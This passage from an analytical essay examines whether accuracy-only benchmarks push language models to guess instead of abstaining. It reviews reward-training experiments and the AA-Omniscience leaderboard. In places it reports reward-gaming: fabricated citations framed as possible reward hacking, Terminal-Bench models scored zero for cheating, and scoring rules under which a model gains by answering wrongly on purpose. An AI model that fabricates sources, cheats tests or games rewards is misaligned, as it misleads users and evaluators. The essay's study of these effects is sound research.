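| Humanity's Last Exam | its own | multiple choice or match with the reference answer | none |

The count of nine out of ten overstates the problem a little. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a limit on length, so "I don't know" is seldom a sensible reply. Most of the others test mathematics, programming or reasoning. None concentrates on the kind of obscure facts that the singleton theorem covers, although GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam do require a lot of knowledge. The survey therefore shows that well-known tests reward guessing, but mostly on questions other than those where pretraining makes errors hardest to avoid.

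WildBench, the exception, uses real user requests and has a language model grade the replies. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with some issues, listing hallucinations among the possible issues, and 3 or 4 to a poor reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user. "I don't know" fits the lower description better, so a reply with a made-up detail could outscore it. Kalai and colleagues base this argument on the rubric's wording and didn't test how judges grade abstentions, so it shows at most that an abstention can score lower than a flawed answer even when partial credit is available.

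Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, reports calibration error next to accuracy. That doesn't necessarily make it another exception, because a model can lower its calibration error without giving fewer wrong answers. If it gets 20% of the questions right, cutting its stated confidence from 90% to 20% reduces the error from 70 points to zero, but 80% of its answers are still wrong. This counts as progress if the user sees "20% confident" beside a false answer, because the error is then hedged. If the chatbot shows only the answer, nothing has changed for the user, and withholding it would often have been better.

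Some of the ten benchmarks had lost importance by late 2026. Three of them came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and were on none of the other leaderboards. Hugging Face retired that leaderboard in March 2025, before the preprint came out. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the most widely reported version of SWE-bench, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it as flawed.

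Humanity's Last Exam is still in use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues that used it as the hardest of three tiers and put MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark, in the easiest.

Newer tests don't necessarily score differently. Naboulsi reports that in August 2026 the company Artificial Analysis began giving zero to attempts on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, if it found that the model had cheated. An honest failure also scores zero, so trying to cheat doesn't lower a model's expected score when it has no legitimate solution.

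Ravikumar reaches the same conclusion as the survey from a different list of benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), none of which gives credit for abstaining. These benchmarks are older, though, and calling them dominant in September 2026 seems doubtful. Ravikumar also cites newer factuality leaderboards that do take abstention into account. The premise still holds for most capability tests, but some prominent leaderboards now distinguish a wrong answer from no answer.

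### Premise 3: developers train and select for these scores

Developers care about benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reports results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among others. The card shows that Google wanted readers to see the scores, but not that anyone there rejected a model for abstaining too often, and the preprint gives no such case for any developer. Kalai and colleagues claim only that optimising models for these benchmarks "may therefore foster hallucinations", and in their post for OpenAI they blame evaluations "partly" for the persistence of the problem.

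A benchmark can supply the reward in training or help a developer choose which version to release. Ravikumar distinguishes both uses from deciding how cautious a product should be, for example in medicine or law, since changing a benchmark wouldn't settle that question.

The effect of training is the easiest to study, since researchers can change the reward and see what the model does. Companies make release decisions internally, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons, and the evidence doesn't always support the premise that companies select models for accuracy. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was two points less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and then advertised its lower error rate. The company may have chosen the newer model because it did better on other tests, but it wasn't selecting on SimpleQA accuracy alone.

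The premise also holds only if guessing carries over from tests to ordinary use. A model that learns to give some answer to every mathematics problem might still admit that it doesn't know a stranger's birthday. But Ravikumar cites one result that suggests such habits can carry over. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made models more likely to invoke tools they didn't have, although the training involved no tools.

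Post-training with reinforcement learning made GPT-4's confidence less reliable, and people often take this as further support for the premise. But the training also used human preferences, which could have had the same effect, so the loss of calibration doesn't show that accuracy scoring was responsible.

### Invented references, before and after post-training

Naboulsi tried to separate the effects of incentive and ability, which the preprint names as causes but doesn't test separately. The study used 900 questions about case law, scientific papers and medicine. One third asked for well-known references, one third for real but seldom-cited references, and one third for references that don't exist. If failure to retrieve references were the only cause, a model should do equally badly on the seldom-cited and non-existent ones. If it invents more references for one of these groups than the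 other, that failure is not the whole explanation.

Twelve versions of open models answered the questions, some from before post-training and some from after. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. This fits Kalai and Vempala's concession that pretraining gives no statistical reason for invented references. Base models may also invent few references because they give few references at all.

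Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that the rise would be greatest where inventing a reference was most tempting. The test found no such effect, but it had only a 73% chance of detecting one of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised the chance to 83%, and still found no effect; the estimate was slightly negative.

The prompt made a clearer difference. Asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 percentage points more than in base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without telling it which references were real. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mostly because that output had more citations. A careless grader would therefore reward fabrication. But a model that has learned to follow instructions will also supply references when asked, even without a reward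 for inventing them. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle it.

The percentages have some limitations. A language model with web search judged whether each reference existed, but its searches worked badly for part of the study, so it counted some real works as invented. Only one person checked its judgements. The models tested were open ones with 8 to 72 billion parameters, smaller than the leading commercial systems.

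### Objections and replies

#### Wrong answers can be cheap

In programming, a wrong attempt is often hardly worse than no attempt, because if a test suite rejects a faulty patch, the model or the user can try again. In those cases, SWE-bench's error penalty of 0 is about right.

Kalai and colleagues can accept this objection, because their proposal allows a confidence threshold of zero, with an instruction to make a best guess. They still name SWE-bench as a benchmark that should state a confidence target. The case for a penalty there depends on how good the tests are. A patch can pass weak tests and break something else, and many users have no tests and must review the code themselves. But the objection is correct for code that tests check thoroughly, and right-or-wrong scoring does no harm there.

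#### Hallucination may come from the architecture

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) is a point-by-point rebuttal of the preprint. They argue that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn associations between pieces of text and have no access to the world it describes. Where the training data are sparse, the model continues the pattern with something plausible. In their view, the model doesn't choose to guess, because it can't withhold output and no change to the reward can give it that ability.

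The claim about withholding output misdescribes what models do. "I don't know" is text like any other, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that a model can learn to abstain as a pattern in text. They deny that it can tell when abstaining is appropriate, but a model's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, though not very well.

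Their experimental evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and makes the system abstain if the claim fails. They report that it stopped every false answer. The experiment didn't vary incentives, so it can't show whether they matter. The oracle is also similar to the preprint's example of a system that never hallucinates, the database with a calculator. Both work only for facts in their databases.

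Ackermann and Emanuilov also say OpenAI views hallucination as merely a product of bad incentives. But OpenAI's preprint has a longer section on errors from pretraining than on grading, so the two sides agree more than the rebuttal suggests. They disagree about whether later training can teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

#### Models may not know which answers are wrong

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes a stronger case for a limit of this kind. It distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and notes that a calibrated model can lack discrimination entirely.

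A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more, well above any value they found reported for such questions.

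If the 5% is a share of all questions, then out of 100 questions the model that always answers gets 75 right and 25 wrong, while the cautious model gets 36 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 59. Their accuracy scores are 75% and 36%. If each wrong answer loses L points, the scores become 75 − 25L and 36 − 5L, so the cautious model scores higher only if L is above 1.95. A user who thinks a wrong answer is about as bad as a right one is good should prefer the model that always answers.

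This weakens the idea that benchmarks alone keep models guessing. Yona and colleagues suggest that developers are often unwilling to give up so many right answers, and that could be for their users' sake rather than for their rankings. If so, changing the benchmarks would have less effect than Kalai and colleagues hope. But accuracy-only scoring still makes abstention look worse than it is, even for a model that is bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it counts the 39 lost answers and gives no credit for the 20 avoided errors. Yona and colleagues propose keeping the doubtful answers and hedging them, which three-way grading doesn't reward either.

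#### Other causes would remain

No scoring rule would eliminate all falsehoods. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that abstention can't fix errors that come from a wrong model of the world. A language model that is 95% sure of something false will assert it even at a penalty of 9, where the threshold for answering is 90%, and only better information can correct the error.

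*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) lists further explanations for hallucination from the theoretical literature. One group of papers argues that no computable system can answer every question correctly. Another treats a language model as a compressed store of knowledge that loses detail. These accounts are compatible with the argument about incentives, because they explain why a model lacks the right answer or has a wrong one, whereas scoring affects what it does when it is unsure. But they limit how much any change in scoring could reduce hallucination.

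#### Developers have improved models without changing the benchmarks

Ravikumar considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made their models better at abstaining through post-training, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. He replies that the improvement is only partial. *AbstentionBench* found that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, though this comes from only two pairs of models. Ravikumar says the verdict would change if a post-training method brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, without any reform of scoring.

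The objection counts against the preprint's strongest statement, its abstract's claim that the penalising of uncertainty "can only be addressed" by changing how the main benchmarks are scored. A developer can already train a model to guess less, if it is willing to explain the model's lower leaderboard rank to customers.

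## What training rewards do to guessing and abstaining

Naboulsi compared models before and after post-training, which changes many things at once. A cleaner test is to train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards and compare how often they guess. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly with open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

Many of them use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each reply a reward, and the algorithm compares the replies with each other:

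advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a model answers a question four times. One guess happens to be right, two are wrong, and one reply is "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the right guess gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three replies get −0.58 each. So whenever a guess is right, training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly. If no guess is right, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

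Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *TruthRL*. (This is not the Wei who led the SimpleQA work.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on four sets of factual questions. Before training, Llama abstained on about 15% of questions when it had to answer from memory. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, it never abstained. Its share of right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Qwen changed in much the same way.

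Right-or-wrong rewards don't always increase errors, though. When Llama could read retrieved documents, the same training raised its right answers from 37.7% to 52.2% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%. The model still almost stopped abstaining, but its answers improved enough to reduce errors overall.

A model can also stop abstaining without being trained on rewards. Wei and colleagues trained another copy of Llama by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Every example contained an answer, and the trained model answered every question but got only 24.8% right. If a chatbot never abstains, its developer can't assume that the scoring is to blame, because the training examples may have taught it to guess.

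Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied stated confidence instead of abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. A right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.37. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.50, no better than chance. A model with 63% accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same two figures.

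On six other question sets, the training hardly changed accuracy, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so nothing in the training corrected the overconfidence.

*AbstentionBench* tests the related ability to notice that a question has no definite answer. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating the dog's weight. The mathematics questions are ordinary problems stripped of the information needed to solve them. A small model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

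The benchmark's best-known result, a 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training, is weak evidence about rewards. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, learned by imitating written-out reasoning, and neither was itself trained with rewards. Tülu 3 allows a more direct comparison because its developers published a version of the model after each stage of post-training. Abstention fell in the stage that rewarded the model based on whether its answers were right or wrong.

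In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This is mildly encouraging, because it should be easier to train a model to report doubts it already has than to teach it when to doubt.

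### Paying nothing for an abstention and charging for errors

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This uses net score as the training reward, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

If a group consists of one abstention and one false answer, the right-or-wrong reward scores them the same and the model learns nothing. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the false answer −1, so their advantages are 1 and −1. If the answer is right instead, it gets a reward of 1, and the abstention's advantage becomes −1. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its guesses fail and to answer where they succeed.

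The table shows averages over the four sets of questions, answered from memory. Abstentions are the replies that were neither right nor wrong.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
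| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is the best evidence that rewards affect guessing, because the two trained copies of each model differ only in the reward. For Llama, the three-valued reward reduced right answers by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8 points. The three-valued reward is better for a user if a wrong answer does more than about 0.13 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is about 0.17.

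The table also shows that Llama gave many wrong answers before this training began. The right-or-wrong reward raised its error rate by 10 points, while the three-valued reward lowered it by 33. These results are more consistent with scoring sustaining hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues claim, than with scoring creating them. But Meta had already post-trained Llama, so the experiment can't show where the original errors came from.

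A simpler method is to teach a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each training question and, if none was right, relabelled the question with "I don't know". Qwen then gave wrong answers to 11.3% of test questions, slightly fewer than with the three-valued reward, but right answers to only 9.8%. It had learned to abstain on many questions that it could have answered.

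In an early round of experiments, Terven and colleagues compared their version of the error penalty (1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one) with a right-or-wrong reward on three models and two sets of questions. They scored both versions of each model with the penalty, and the version trained with it did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. But it beat always abstaining in only one of the six.

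Another variant, in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), gives a model a fixed reward, above 0 and at most 1, for abstaining partway through its reasoning. A developer can raise this reward to make the model abstain more often.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward called RLCR, which asks the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtracts the Brier score from the point for being right:

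reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

At 90% stated confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 20%, the reward falls to 0.36 and the penalty to 0.04. A model that is 70% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%.

The point for being right is essential. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right expects a reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This always increases with p, so the model should give its best answer. Without the point, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn the maximum of 0. A model less than 50% sure could then raise its reward by making its answer worse.

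RLCR kept most of the gain in accuracy and removed almost all of the calibration error on the type of question used in training:

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

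Training on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could have produced the improvement by itself. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the same prompt to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and that model's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

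A developer could get much of this benefit without changing the reward, by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. When Damani and colleagues did this, the second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. For mathematics, the second model was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's main practical advantage is that it needs one model instead of two.

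The RLCR model still answers every question, and 38% of its HotpotQA answers are wrong. It learns to give a confidence score with each answer, but the score doesn't help users who never see it.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a different proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score:

reward = log(q) if the answer is right, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong

A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −2.30, and one at 50% scores −0.69. A model that is 70% likely to be right expects −0.61 if it reports 70% and −0.76 if it reports 90%. (The researchers cap the most extreme confidences, because a confident error could otherwise cost an infinite amount, and rescale the rewards.)

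Even with a point added for correctness, training answers on this score can reward deliberate errors. A model that is 50% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it gives that answer and reports 50% confidence, but it scores 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model answer first and training only the confidence it states afterward, so a worse answer can't earn a higher reward.

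On trivia questions, this method cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Calibration also improved in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A small classifier using the model's internal state did as well on calibration but was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Like RLCR, the method doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers.

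### How a penalty can silence a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with an error penalty can make a model abstain on every question, including those it can answer. This happens because the model learns by small adjustments. The same penalty is correct for a perfectly rational model.

Suppose that half of the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average and answering a hard one loses 2.2, so the model should answer only the easy ones. But answering everything loses 0.8 per question on average, so early training mainly pushes the model to answer less. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, this also lowers its chance of answering the easy ones.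 With a separate setting for each question, only the hard ones would be affected.

Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it has little chance to learn that answering easy questions pays. Let P be the chance that it answers a question, and let v be the internal number that determines P. Training changes v in proportion to

P(1 − P) × [expected score of answering − β(v − v₀)]

The second term in the brackets is an anchor, a standard part of reinforcement learning that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. The original value of v is v₀, and β is the strength of the pull. Developers often rely on this anchor to prevent extreme changes, but P(1 − P) multiplies both the anchor and the reward. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so both become about 250 times weaker. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from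 a negative number towards zero, so the training looks successful.

Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by making its first word a choice between answering and refusing. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

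A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions it could answer. This was a single run, but it suggests that the collapse may be temporary in larger models. A developer who stopped training early would not see the recovery.

GRPO adds another problem when most replies in a group are abstentions. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 3 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A right answer in its place would have +2.65. The model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, with a threshold of 50%, whatever penalty the developer set.

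Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL did not collapse. Its penalty was already 1, so the cancellation made no difference, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points. The second reason is hard to confirm from the published results. Before training, both models got well under half of the test questions right, with or without retrieved documents, although the training questions may have been easier. TruthRL also let models abstain in their own words, which Che and colleagues didn't test.

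Their remedy is to make the model answer every training question and report a confidence, and to apply the threshold only when people use the model. The reward is similar to RLCR's but gives twice as much weight to being right. With RLCR's weighting, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward, so training barely rewards improvement on hard questions. Doubling the weight raises the gain to 0.0103. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that the model can state it in words.

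### Changing the penalty or the topic

A model that adjusted its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt could serve many uses, but training has mostly failed to produce one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, and its decisions remained insensitive to the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on several penalties, and it responded only weakly to them. According to Moon, they got better results by training a separate model for each penalty, which suggests that the difficulty lies in switching between penalties.

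Terven and colleagues found one possible reason. Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer to the same question. At a threshold of 0.65 the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65, and at 0.85 they are 0.15 and −0.85. The right answer is ahead by 1 point in both cases, so the rewards are the same at both thresholds after the algorithm subtracts their average. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups of responses that contain both answers and abstentions.

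They also compared two versions of Qwen3-14B trained with the same thresholds in their prompts. One version's reward followed the stated threshold, while the other's was always set for 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by about 2 percentage points in both versions. Matching the reward to the prompt therefore made no clear difference, though each run used only 504 training questions and results varied a lot between runs.

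Moon used supervised fine-tuning to teach OLMo 3 7B when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds fixed this, and the model answered more questions at lower thresholds. The two-threshold model had also learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions with that prompt and more than 90% when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added.

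Calibration doesn't transfer reliably to new topics either. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the questions it trained on and 0.21 on the others. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on trivia and then tested it on medical exam questions, where its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions the error didn't improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. A developer would have to check calibration on each kind of question users ask.

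### From small models to commercial ones

These experiments support part of the third premise in the argument by Kalai and colleagues. If a developer uses accuracy as a training reward, the model can stop abstaining, and penalizing errors can make it abstain again. The experiments don't test the other part of the premise, that developers choose which models to release by their accuracy scores.

The experiments also don't show which rewards OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use. Most of them use short questions with one correct answer, which a program or another model can grade. Commercial training also includes long conversations, example replies and human preferences, all of which could encourage or discourage guessing. Larger models may respond differently too, as the late recovery of the 7-billion-parameter model suggests.

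gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstains on SimpleQA, which would be surprising if OpenAI had trained it only with right-or-wrong rewards. An error penalty could explain the abstentions, but so could training examples that include "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't say which rewards led to the improvement in released models.

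## Benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers

Outsiders can't see which rewards the large AI companies use in training, but they can test the released models on a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published such a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It is now part of a widely quoted ranking, so AI companies have a reason to care about it.

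### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped or revised those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt asks for only the answer and says it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong, but it doesn't give the size of the penalty.

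Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8.

| Reply | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | correct | 1 |
| "25" | partially correct | 0 |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | not attempted | 0 |

Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

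- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Its error penalty is 1, so answering raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, illustrate how the measures fit together. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions, and gave partial answers or abstained on the remaining 6%. Its net score is 57 − 37 = 20, which matches its score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from the same month.

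Two other models had higher net scores. The shares of right and wrong answers below for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are calculated from their published net scores and hallucination rates.

| Model (April 2026) | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
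| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |

GPT-5.5 had slightly higher accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro, with about 2 more right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100.

### Why the hallucination rate misleads on its own

GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, but only about 39% of its answers were wrong, leaving aside partial answers. The rate is so much higher because it excludes every question that the model answered correctly.

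*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article from early 2026, mistakenly describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it skipped, it still makes 30 errors, but its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

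Conversely, a model can get a very low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would get 0%. The hallucination rate estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, so it is useful alongside accuracy but a poor basis for choosing a model on its own.

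### Results since the launch

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

The penalty also changed the ranking of models in the launch results. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, got 16%. But GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of the questions and Haiku on about 22%, so Haiku had the higher net score, roughly −6 compared with −10 for GPT-5.

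Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score was 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September, when GPT-6 Astra led. A small part of the rise may come from changes to the grading. Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model more than once, and it reported slightly higher scores after updating several of its tests in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

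In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on this version because the questions are harder, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

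At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, but was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, which means that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It gave very few wrong answers but left a large share of the questions without a full answer.

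### Does the spread count against the argument about accuracy tests?

Hallucination rates differ widely between companies. On the April 2026 leaderboard, the rate was 17% for Grok 4.20 and 86% for GPT-5.5. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that Gemini 3 Flash had reached 91% a few months earlier. All of these companies face the same public accuracy tests.

One reading is that the tests don't determine how a model behaves. If one developer can release a model that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, while its competitors release models that nearly always guess, the difference must come from the developers' own choices or methods. This counts against the claim in Kalai and colleagues' preprint that only changing how the main benchmarks are scored can solve the problem.

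The other reading is that the tests give every developer an incentive to favour guessing, and some resist it more than others. GPT-5.5 fits this reading well, since it had the highest accuracy and attempted nearly every question, despite an instruction in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Researchers at OpenAI, which developed the model, had made the argument about guessing seven months earlier.

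Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a short time later, had an accuracy of about 55% and a hallucination rate of 50%, so the share of wrong answers fell from about 41% to 22%. Artificial Analysis had launched AA-Omniscience shortly before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Google may have responded to the penalised scores in developing Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But the order of events is weak evidence, because Google could have started work on the problem earlier or for other reasons.

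This evidence is consistent with the claim that accuracy tests encourage guessing, but not with the stronger claim that developers can't do much until the tests change. Some of the spread in hallucination rates may also have nothing to do with incentives. A model that is bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones will have a high hallucination rate even if its developer wants it to be cautious.

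### Its weight in the Intelligence Index

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise errors, because a separate hallucination test does little if developers care more about other scores. AA-Omniscience partly met this demand in January 2026, when it became part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number per model. Developers quote this number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, for example, cites the index and lists AA-Omniscience as one of its components.

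In version 5.0.1, current in November 2026, AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the index. The index doesn't use the net score. Accuracy counts for 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, so a model can earn up to 15 points out of 100:

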